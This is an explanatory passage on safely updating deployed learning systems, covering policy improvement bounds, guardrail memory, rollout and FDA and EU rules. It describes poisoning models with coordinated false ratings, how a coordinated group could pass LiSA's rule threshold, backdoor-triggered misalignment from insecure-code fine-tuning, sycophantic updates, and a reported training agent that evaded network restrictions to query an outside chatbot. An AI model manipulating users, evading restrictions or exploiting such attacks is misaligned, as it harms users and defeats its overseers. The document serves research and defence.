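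Whether training finds this strategy depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. Krueger and colleagues built a small test in which a learner's reward depends on its present action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating represents changing the environment now to gain later, which the designers want to prevent. They make the learner optimize only its immediate reward, so it should defect.

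Ordinary policy-gradient learners nearly always defected. The result changed with population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, cooperation often became dominant. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but those that had cooperated scored better when the program compared them, so it copied them.

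In a simulated news feed with 20 recommenders, population-based training improved accuracy and changed the readers faster than ordinary training did. Above 60 per cent accuracy, it also changed them more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Context swapping, one remedy, rotates the learners among copies of the environment so that the later benefits of one learner's actions go to its successor. It worked in small tests but failed in the news feed. Krueger and colleagues wrote the readers' shifting tastes into the simulation, so the experiment shows what an algorithm can exploit but does not measure how much real readers change.

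These results complicate one of OpenAI's announced fixes, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Waiting longer to measure satisfaction would catch the false booking, because the passenger would have missed the flight by then. But it would also let training reward a model for making its users easier to satisfy, which short-term rewards tend not to do. Williams and colleagues tried rewards over as many as ten steps of a conversation and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but training was so unstable that this is weak evidence either way.

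### False ratings

Some users rate dishonestly on purpose. Honest ratings may not outnumber theirs on a particular topic, because honest ratings are spread over thousands of topics. If 100 false ratings all support one claim about an obscure company and 10,000 honest ratings concern other things, every rating about that company is false.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this on open models with 7 billion parameters. The attacker could only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. With 200 false ratings among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 51 to 65 per cent of two-way questions, up from 5 per cent. In a second experiment, on false financial news, success depended much more on the number of false ratings than on their share. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false claim 73 per cent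 of the time, up from 34 per cent. A test of general knowledge showed no meaningful decline, so it would not have revealed the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. After training on similar amounts of false ratings, it went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. When half of 10,000 ratings were false, only 16 per cent of answers contained false content. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60 per cent of open-ended solutions after only 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to make it assert something new. They could not test commercial systems, which may filter or limit ratings, but the code result is still worrying for any product that trains on programmers' feedback.

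### Selection on the same signal

A company can instead use the same feedback to choose among fixed candidates in an A/B test, but this doesn't make the signal any better. OpenAI's test favoured the flattering model. In the therapy example, a model that encourages only vulnerable users would beat a sound one by 80.2 per cent to 79.0, so the harm would appear as an improvement. If code assistants were compared on acceptance rate alone, one that made five safe suggestions a day would beat one that made a hundred useful ones.

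As with the robot arm, however, selection can only pick a behaviour that some candidate already has. The model that Williams and colleagues started from gave mostly unproblematic answers, so choosing among a few mild variants of it would probably have yielded, at worst, a somewhat flattering model. Refining the model instead made it harmful within a few rounds. Similarly, false ratings can affect which candidate is chosen, but they can't teach any candidate a new falsehood. The company can also take its time examining a fixed pool, whereas producing a new version every five hours would give it 33 to examine each week.

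The limit disappears if one of the candidates was trained on user ratings, as GPT-4o's update was. It also weakens when selection is repeated. Population-based training, which is a selection procedure, found the strategy that its individual learners had missed. A company that compares versions on live users, keeps the winner and trains the next versions from it runs a similar loop. That loop could favour versions that change their users, even if each training step rewards only the immediate response. Nobody seems to have measured this in a real product.

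Long A/B tests with fixed groups have a related problem, because each version gets its later ratings from people it has already influenced, and those who disliked it may have left. Moving users between versions, as in context swapping, would reduce this effect but make it harder to trace slow harm to the version that caused it.

### Storing corrections outside the model

Live feedback can also change a system's behaviour without changing the model. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) does this for a guardrail, a component that decides whether to allow or refuse an AI agent's proposed action. A periodic offline process turns users' reports of wrong decisions into short written rules and stores them in a memory. For each new case, the system retrieves the relevant rules and adds them to the guardrail's instructions. The rules change the system's policy, but engineers can read and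 delete each one.

A few mistaken reports could produce a bad rule, so Kim and colleagues make broad rules pass a test before the guardrail sees them. If s reports support a rule and c contradict it, its confidence is

$$\text{Conf}=Q_{\delta}\bigl(\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+c)\bigr)$$

This is a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. The beta distribution describes which accuracy rates are plausible given the reports, and Q_δ is the value that the true rate falls below with probability δ. With δ set to 5 per cent, the confidence is:

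| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Share that agree | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 0.72 |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.53 |

With a threshold of 0.7, a rule would need eight unopposed reports to take effect. The operator can set a higher threshold for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them.

Broad rules fail where similar cases need different answers. Sharing information with a colleague may be fine for routine coordination but wrong when the information is a client's insurance details. Where reports conflict like this, the system writes narrower local rules and passes them to the guardrail along with their counts. These rules are exempt from the threshold, which would remove the exceptions they are meant to record.

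On three benchmarks of privacy and harmful agent tasks, LiSA outperformed the fixed guardrail and other memory-based methods. Local rules contributed most of the improvement, and the threshold made it more stable when reports were unreliable. Performance held up when 20 per cent of the reported labels were wrong, but all the reports were simulated and the errors were random flips. Random errors rarely support the same false rule, so they seldom push one over the threshold. A coordinated group could submit the same false label every time, and in the example above it would need only eight reports to pass the threshold. It might need fewer in an area where reports already conflict, because local rules don't have to meet the threshold.

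## Checking each update to a deployed policy

A test result applies only to the policy that engineers tested. If the arm completes 300 runs without throwing a part, they can be 95 per cent confident that its policy throws fewer than one part in 100. The next training step produces a different policy, and the 300 runs are not direct evidence about that one. Even a small step can do harm. When the estimates for carrying and tossing are nearly equal, a slight change in either can reverse the arm's choice. In the blending experiment of Wang and colleagues, some policies partway between two good ones were very bad.

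Updating a deployed policy carries three risks. The policy may do damage while it explores, because it has to try actions whose results it can't predict. The finished update may be worse than the policy it replaces. And training may remove a safety property that the reward doesn't measure. For example, a robot arm that earns a reward of 1 for each part it puts in the bin could learn to swing through the aisle where people walk, and its success rate might rise. A method that controls one of these risks may not control the others.

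### Testing a new version on old runs

Comparing two versions side by side takes many trials, half of which run an unproven policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead tests the new version using data from runs the installed policy has already produced. Engineers choose a minimum performance ρ₋, typically that of the installed policy, and a failure probability δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy with performance below ρ₋ is at most δ. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns nothing and the installed policy stays in place.

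The method relies on importance sampling, which reweights each logged run by how much more or less likely the new version was to act in the same way:

$$X=R\,\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

R is the return of the run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the installed policy grips firmly 50 per cent of the time and carries at medium speed 40 per cent of the time, and the new version raises these to 90 and 80 per cent, a successful run with both choices counts as (0.9/0.5) × (0.8/0.4) = 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 successes. The average of X over the log is an unbiased estimate of the new version's success rate and, unlike FQE, doesn't require fitting a network.

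To turn the average into a lower bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, Thomas and colleagues cap each X at a number c and subtract two margins:

$$\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Here n is the number of test runs, and Ȳ and s² are the mean and variance of the capped values. Suppose the installed policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the new version 85 per cent, s² is 1.7 and the cap is 3.6. For δ = 5 per cent, 160 runs give a lower bound of only 37 per cent. Raising the bound to 70 per cent, the installed policy's rate, takes about 930 runs. The production line generates these runs anyway, so they use up no trials.

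Long runs need far more data. If the new version is 10 per cent more likely than the old one to take each of 100 logged actions, the run gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, and a few such runs dominate the average. The engineers also need to know how likely the installed policy was to take each action, which they can record for software but not for human operators. If the installed policy always takes the same action in a given state, the log has no data on any other action there, so the estimate for a version that prefers another action is too low. This is safe but blocks good updates.

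Searching for a policy and testing it on the same runs would invalidate the guarantee. If the engineers test two versions on the same data and each could pass by mistake with probability δ, the chance of accepting a bad one can reach 2δ, and a search considers far more than two versions. The algorithm therefore searches on a fifth of the runs, picks one candidate and tests it once on the rest.

On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak motor must rock a car up a hill, this strict bound allowed an improvement after 900 runs. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average could vary, needed as few as 50 runs but is only approximately valid. Both bounds wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time on this problem, below the 5 per cent allowed.

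The guarantee assumes that the environment stays the same, and Thomas and colleagues warn that it is only approximate if the environment changes. If the gripper pads have worn since the arm recorded the log, a new version can pass the test and still perform below the minimum.

### Changing only what the log supports

Training can also avoid changes that the log poorly supports. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action occurs in each state in the log. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the installed policy, the baseline. It can divide the remaining probability freely among the other actions.

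Suppose the baseline occasionally takes a shortcut that succeeds half the time. The log contains three shortcuts, and by luck all three succeeded. With a threshold of 10, the methods choose as follows:

| Action | Logged tries | Success in log | Real success | Baseline | Ordinary training | Baseline bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow carry | 177 | 60% | 60% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium carry | 120 | 70% | 70% | 40% | 0% | 99% |
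| Shortcut | 3 | 100% | 50% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Resulting success rate | | | | 63.9% | 50.0% | 69.8% |

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by no more than

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}-\hat\Delta$$

where V_max is the largest possible return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Δ̂ is the improvement predicted from the log. One of the test problems is a grid of 25 squares with four actions and γ = 0.95. For N = 10 and δ = 5 per cent, the first term is about 180, although no policy there can be worth more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million. The theorem therefore shows that the idea is sound with enough data, but it can't explain good results at a threshold of 10.

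The experiments provide better evidence for small thresholds. Laroche and colleagues repeated the procedure 100,000 times on the grid, with newly generated logs each time, and examined the worst 1 per cent of results. The baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary training beat the baseline on average but fairly often learned a disastrous policy, sometimes even from a large log. Baseline bootstrapping nearly always matched or beat the baseline, even in the worst 1 per cent of results. One variant may take rarely logged actions less often than the baseline, but never more often. It did better in most scenarios, although it lacks the guarantee.

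The caution is a drawback when the baseline is bad, because almost any change then helps. In that case, ordinary training did better on small logs. The method also needs access to the baseline and a way to count states. For a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously, Laroche and colleagues replaced the counts with a measure of closeness to logged states. A standard deep-learning method made the helicopter's average performance worse. Baseline bootstrapping improved it, and with a threshold of at least 8 also improved the average of the worst tenth of runs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that a softer version of the rule improved both safety and average performance.

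### A budget for exploration

Neither method limits the damage that a policy does while it explores. Conservative bandits do this by limiting the total loss of reward. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 per cent of its revenue at any point. In their formulation, the learner must at all times have earned at least a share 1 − α of what the default option would have earned:

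$$Z_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s}-(1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every }t$$

Z_t is the budget after t rounds, μ₀ the average reward of the default option, and μ_{I_s} the average reward of the option chosen in round s.

If the installed policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time and α is 10 per cent, each run of it adds 0.07 to the budget. An untried version might always fail, so running it once could reduce the budget by 0.63, which is what nine runs of the installed policy add. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, but runs it only if a cautious estimate of the budget stays at or above zero. Otherwise it runs the installed policy.

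As the new version succeeds, the lower bound on its success rate rises and each further run carries a smaller penalty, which falls to zero once the bound passes 63 per cent. With the paper's simplest confidence formula, a version that succeeds 85 per cent of the time needs about 40 runs to lift its lower bound above zero and about 1,000 to lift it above 63 per cent. It would need far fewer with a formula designed for success-or-failure results.

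With high probability, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round. Wu and colleagues show that it adds a term to the worst-case regret, and that any algorithm that satisfies the constraint must add some such term. They also show that the obvious alternative, running the default until the reserve is large enough to cover any later loss, multiplies the worst-case regret.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the constraint to choices that depend on the situation, such as the type of part. Both papers constrain expected reward, so a run of bad luck can still push actual output below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the reward actually received, for uses such as health care and investment.

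These methods assume that each option has a fixed average reward. A lineage's average reward can change from one version to the next, so the factory would have to treat each new version as a new option with a lower bound of zero. The budget also measures only lost reward, and nine successful runs don't make up for a thrown part that injures a worker on the next one.

### A hundred updates

A small risk per update becomes a large one if updates are frequent. If each of 100 independent updates has a 1 per cent chance of being worse than the policy before it, the chance that at least one is worse is

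$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the engineers can allow each update a risk of 0.05 per cent. This works even if the risks aren't independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

Updates that share data are not independent, which makes their combined risk easy to miscalculate. Thomas and colleagues also proposed running their algorithm repeatedly, and originally said the risk of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017). He added that nobody had shown whether the slightly lower limit 1 − (1 − δ)^k also holds, since the rounds share training data. With δ at 5 per cent, the corrected limit reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds.

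Because δ appears inside a logarithm, a much stricter test needs only moderately more data. In the earlier example, lowering δ from 5 to 0.05 per cent raises the number of test runs from about 930 to about 2,100. But if each of the 100 updates needs its own test runs, the total is about 210,000. Reusing old test runs would avoid most of these, but it introduces bias because earlier results have influenced which policy is tested. Thomas and colleagues still recommend reuse because they expect the bias to be small compared with how conservative the strict bound is. They reused test runs in their repeated-update experiments, so the low error rates are evidence that reuse works in practice but don't guarantee that it is safe.

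In those experiments the minimum, ρ₋, stayed at the level of the first policy, so an arm that had improved from 70 to 85 per cent could drop back to 71 without breaking the guarantee. The engineers can raise the minimum after each update, but they then need a good estimate of how well the current version performs.

### Planning when to update

Updating less often means fewer risky steps and can make each step safer. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, plan the dates of all updates before anyone has trained the new versions. They have in mind settings such as medical devices, where a manufacturer may have to describe future changes before making them.

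A training process produces a new candidate in each of T periods, and the plan m specifies which candidate is in use at each time. The aim is to

$$\max_m\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}V(\pi_{m(t)})\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=2}^{T}\mathbf 1\{V(\pi_{m(t)})<V(\pi_{m(t-1)})\}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

V is the value of a policy. The second sum counts unsafe updates, which replace the policy in use with a worse one. ε is the total risk budget, so with ε at 0.05, the chance of even one unsafe update is at most 5 per cent.

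Their theory treats a policy's value as a steady improvement of μ per period plus random variation of size σ. After a wait of h periods, the chance that the newest candidate is worse than the installed one is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu\sqrt h}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The improvement grows in proportion to h and the random variation only to √h, so waiting makes an improvement easier to distinguish from chance. If μ is half of σ, the figures for 144 periods are:

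| Periods between updates | Updates | Risk per update | Expected unsafe updates | Average age of installed policy, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 31% | 44 | 0 |
| 4 | 36 | 16% | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 9 | 2.3% | 0.20 | 7.5 |
| 36 | 4 | 0.13% | 0.005 | 17.5 |

For long horizons, Zhou and colleagues find that the best interval is roughly (2σ²/μ²) ln(T/ε). In this example, each tenfold cut in the risk budget would add about 18 periods to each wait. The best plan also updates more often while learning is fast and reliable.

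To find a plan for real data, the method uses past training histories to estimate the average value of each candidate and the risk of each possible switch. It treats the plan as a path through time, where each step adds the value of the policy in use and uses up some of the risk budget. Dynamic programming then finds the path with the highest total value within the budget. The method can add the risks together even if the updates depend on each other.

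In a simulation with fast, reliable learning and a budget of 0.01, the plan achieved 82 per cent of the gain from updating in every period, compared with 53 per cent for the best fixed interval. Dividing the risk equally among updates trailed the full method by at most 6 points across all settings.

The fourth setting used records of 19,285 patients from the International Stroke Trial, which had assigned aspirin at random. The candidates were rules for deciding who should receive aspirin. Updating at all 45 opportunities would have led to about 22.5 unsafe updates, so a typical update was as likely to make the rule worse as better. The method scheduled no update until the budget reached about 0.43, so with a budget of 0.05 the hospital would have kept its first rule throughout. That may well be the right decision, but careful scheduling can't compensate for training that barely improves the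 policy.

The comparisons are slightly optimistic because Zhou and colleagues used the same estimates to choose the plans and to score them. Those estimates can also be too low, in which case a plan exceeds its real budget. An extended version uses upper confidence bounds to prevent this, but it needs many independent training histories. The stroke experiment resampled a single dataset 500 times, which doesn't produce independent histories.

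Two of the method's assumptions matter more for a policy that learns in use. The first is that candidates improve on average from one period to the next, but the drop at the start of fine-tuning violates this. The second is that the choice of installed policy doesn't affect the training data, but a system trained on live feedback learns from what its current version does. The budget also counts unsafe updates without regard to their size, so a drop from 70 to 69.9 per cent uses as much of the budget as a drop from 70 to 40 per cent.

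### Protecting what the reward leaves out

An update that passes every test of the policy's value can still make the arm dangerous. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) limits the policy's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, so that training on a new task can't remove safe behaviour learned on an old one.

The engineers first supply a function that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. They don't need to know the exact probabilities. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The program lists all these states with their safe actions, and this list is the demonstration data.

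It then looks for the largest box around the current parameters in which every policy chooses a safe action in every listed state. To check infinitely many policies at once, it passes ranges of parameter values through the network and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, this total must exceed M/(1 + M). With two safe actions, the total must exceed 2/3, so at least one of them has a probability above 1/3. The unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe.

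Training on the new task proceeds as usual, except that after each update the program moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge:

$$\theta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}(\hat\theta,\ \theta_0-\alpha,\ \theta_0+\alpha)$$

Here θ₀ holds the original parameters, α the half-widths of the box and θ̂ the updated parameters. If a parameter starts at 0.80 with a half-width of 0.05 and an update moves it to 0.92, the program sets it to 0.85.

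Anisimov and colleagues tested this on two small grid worlds with ten random seeds each. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses ice with holes in it, and the second task puts the holes in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the first task. After training on the second task, the averages were:

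| Method | Safe choices in critical states, first task | Safe runs, first task | Reward, first task | Reward, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With unrestricted fine-tuning, the agent forgot the safe action in only 12 per cent of the critical states, but those states were on its usual route.

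The other grid world, in which the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, shows how tests can miss such a loss. The two other methods left unsafe choices in 7 per cent of the critical states on average. The agent never reached those states on the first task, so every run was safe and a test based on complete runs would have passed both methods. SafeAdapt removed the unsafe choices, but its reward on the first task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted fine-tuning.

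The guarantee covers only the listed states and the labels the engineers gave them. In a small grid the list can be complete, but a camera on an arm can produce more images than anyone can list. A certificate based on a sample of those images would not cover the rest. The guarantee also doesn't cover hazards that exist only in the new task. If the factory moves the arm next to a different aisle, the certificate for the old location doesn't protect people in the new aisle.

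The theorem also assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action, but a policy that explores picks its actions at random. With two safe actions, the unsafe ones could still have a combined probability of almost a third, so the certificate doesn't make exploration safe. A shield, which overrides forbidden actions just before the robot takes them, does work during exploration. Anisimov and colleagues point out that shields typically need a model of the environment and can hide that the underlying policy has forgotten how to behave safely. For the arm, a physical barrier or a limit switch would be a simple shield, and would be sensible whatever the training method.

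### Fine-tuning and the safety training of language models

Fine-tuning a language model can unintentionally weaken its earlier training to refuse dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that even ordinary instruction data with no harmful examples had this effect, although harmful data weakened refusals more.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security holes. On a small set of selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class. In another experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The misaligned answers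 then appeared only with that phrase, so testers who didn't know it would have missed them.

Live feedback could produce similar training data by accident, because programmers sometimes accept code with security holes they haven't noticed. Hillel and colleagues showed that deliberately false ratings can teach a model to write insecure code. They didn't test whether honest but careless ratings could cause a broader loss of safety.

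The loss does not always occur and is hard to predict, as the mixed results of Eshuijs and colleagues showed in 2026. Harm can appear late in training, so a policy that passes a safety test at an early checkpoint may still be unsafe in its final version.

There is no obvious way to apply SafeAdapt to such models. Nobody can list every request that calls for a refusal, and the same request may be acceptable from one user and dangerous from another. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on testing finished versions.

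### Held-out tests and staged rollout

A held-out safety test is a set of situations that the developers use neither for training nor for choosing among versions. If a new model passes 300 randomly drawn test requests without a failure, its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. Developers need to repeat the test for each new version.

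A test becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the developers reject versions that fail and adjust the training until one passes, they are selecting for versions that do well on these particular requests. A company that releases a new version every few hours, as Cursor does, needs a regular supply of new test cases. The apple-collecting agent suggests that some of these cases should place the system directly in dangerous situations that may rarely arise in ordinary use.

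In a staged rollout, the company gives a new version to a small share of users or machines and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from a bad update, but it also makes a rare fault less likely to show up. If an update makes the arm throw one part in 1,000, a stage of 500 runs has a 39 per cent chance of revealing it. The factory needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. A service with millions of users reaches such numbers within minutes, but the trial helps only if someone recognises the fault. GPT-4o's flattering update passed its trial with a small group of users because they liked it.

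Neither check catches slow harms. Laroche and colleagues mention crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a decision may take several years to appear. By then, the company may have completed the rollout and replaced the policy several times.

### What rollback can undo

Rollback means reinstalling an earlier version. It works best if the company releases updates as separate versions and stores each one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. For a system that learns continuously, engineers have to save copies regularly and restore everything that affects behaviour, including memories, written rules and the data waiting for the next round of training. If they restore only the model, the next update will train it on data the faulty version produced.

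The old version may also perform worse than it did when it was tested, because the gripper pads have worn or users now ask for different things. Some systems are also hard to update. Laroche and colleagues note that many policies run on large numbers of independent devices that can't be patched quickly.

Reinstalling an earlier policy doesn't reverse what the faulty one has done. It doesn't heal an injured worker, recover leaked data, get a passenger onto a missed flight or remove insecure code that programmers have copied into their own products. People who followed bad advice may have made decisions they can't take back. Users who left may not return, and those who changed their habits may not change back. If such harms are possible, engineers have to prevent them before the system acts, by limiting what it can reach.

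These limits also matter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and other work involving tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run evaded network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

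## Legal approval of systems that change after release

Some systems, such as medical devices, need legal approval before a company can sell them. The approval applies to the version that the regulator examined. A policy that engineers choose from a pool and freeze stays identical to that version, but one they keep refining soon differs from it. A company that released a new version every few hours, as Cursor does, would need a new approval each time.

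A policy that engineers fine-tune in a test cell and then freeze is as easy to approve as one they select. Updates after release make approval harder. Regulators have responded by approving some future changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass.

### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally file a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews along with the device. The agency explains how to write one for AI-enabled devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, reissued by the FDA in August 2025, keeps the same three-part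 structure:

- a description of each planned change and the performance it should achieve;
- a modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The protocol is the longest part and has four components:

| Component | What the manufacturer sets out in advance |
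|---|---|
| Data | Where new data will come from, whether it represents the patients, and how test data will stay separate from training data |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining |
| Testing | The measures, statistical tests and pass marks |
| Release | How updates reach devices, what the manufacturer tells users, and how it monitors the results |

The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the version it replaces. Suppose a plan allows accuracy to fall by at most 2 points. If the manufacturer compared each update only with the version it replaced, ten updates could lower accuracy by 20 points. Comparing with the original limits the total loss to 2 points, and comparing with the replaced version shows whether earlier gains have been lost.

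If a version fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable for a fault such as a loose cable, but a manufacturer that wants to retest may wrongly blame an outside cause.

Plans can cover retraining to improve performance, new input sources (such as another scanner model), and use in a specific group of patients within the population the FDA has already approved. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also wants plans to contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Ten independent changes allow 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone would test one by one.

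The recommendations are not binding, but manufacturers have to follow an approved plan. If they depart from it, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the device. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

Plans may include automatic updates, which software installs without human review. The FDA says it will consider them, but it notes that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit their extent. The plan should also state how often updates will happen, from once a year to continuously, and whether every device gets the same update or each adapts to its own hospital or patients. None of the six hypothetical devices in the guidance retrains itself, so manufacturers have little help in planning for devices that do.

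These plans suit periodic retraining better than learning by trial and error, because the protocol requires a test after training and before use. A policy that explores would have to try untested actions on patients.

Other countries may adopt similar rules. To harmonise regulation, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has issued guidance on change control plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

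### From a planned update to a new application

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is an intensive care program that reads signals such as a patient's heart trace and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the share of unstable episodes it detects (its sensitivity) stays within a set margin of the original's.

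The FDA gives no numbers, but suppose the original model detects 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. If the 90 per cent figure is exact, a retrained model passes only if the lower confidence bound on its sensitivity is above 87 per cent. A model that detects 270 of 300 test episodes has a lower bound of about 87.2 per cent, so it passes. One that detects 180 of 200 has the same detection rate but fails, because its lower bound is 86.5 per cent. If a model passes this test and false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can release the update without applying to the FDA, provided it revises the label, informs users and files the test results in its own records.

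In a later round of retraining, the manufacturer notices that the model can also predict instability before it begins. Such predictions could help patients a great deal, and the manufacturer wants to add them to the device's stated uses. But the plan covers only detection and has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must file a new application.

A planned change can also require a new application if the manufacturer departs from the plan in carrying it out. In another example, the plan allows retraining of software that recommends ventilator settings, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new application, even if the retrained model performs very well.

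A third device analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its plan lets the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not heat-sensing cameras or a version for patients. A patient version might involve no change to the model, but it creates new risks because patients can't judge the output as a doctor would.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components of regulated products. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these rules. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

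Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Under the same recital, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. Article 43 makes this exemption binding and requires the provider to describe the changes in the technical documentation.

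The exemption resembles the FDA's plans but is much less detailed. The Act does not make clear how specific a provider's advance description of a change must be. A provider could write only "retraining on new data" or give pass marks for every group of users.

Anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system may take on the provider's duties, as datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased system on its own patients could therefore become responsible for assessing it.

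Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain.

Such a loop could arise in the intensive-care program. Suppose it sounds 100 alarms, 60 of them for patients who would have become unstable, and nurses act in time to keep 40 of those patients stable. The hospital's records then show 20 correct alarms and 80 that look false. A model retrained on these records would learn not to sound alarms for the patients whom alarms had helped most. To break the loop, the manufacturer could ask doctors to review the alarms that led to treatment, or leave those cases out of the training data.

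This duty covers only high-risk systems, and a general chat assistant usually isn't one. So even if the duty had been in force, it probably would not have applied to the update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

### Which duties apply now

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* and Arthur Cox, both from law firms, give the new dates:

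| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025 | In force |
| Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

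The duty to address feedback loops and the requirement to reassess a modified system are both part of the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. Medical devices still need approval under separate EU law.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the guidelines cover only which systems count as high-risk and leave the obligations to later guidance. Providers therefore could not use them to find out how precise their description of a future change must be.

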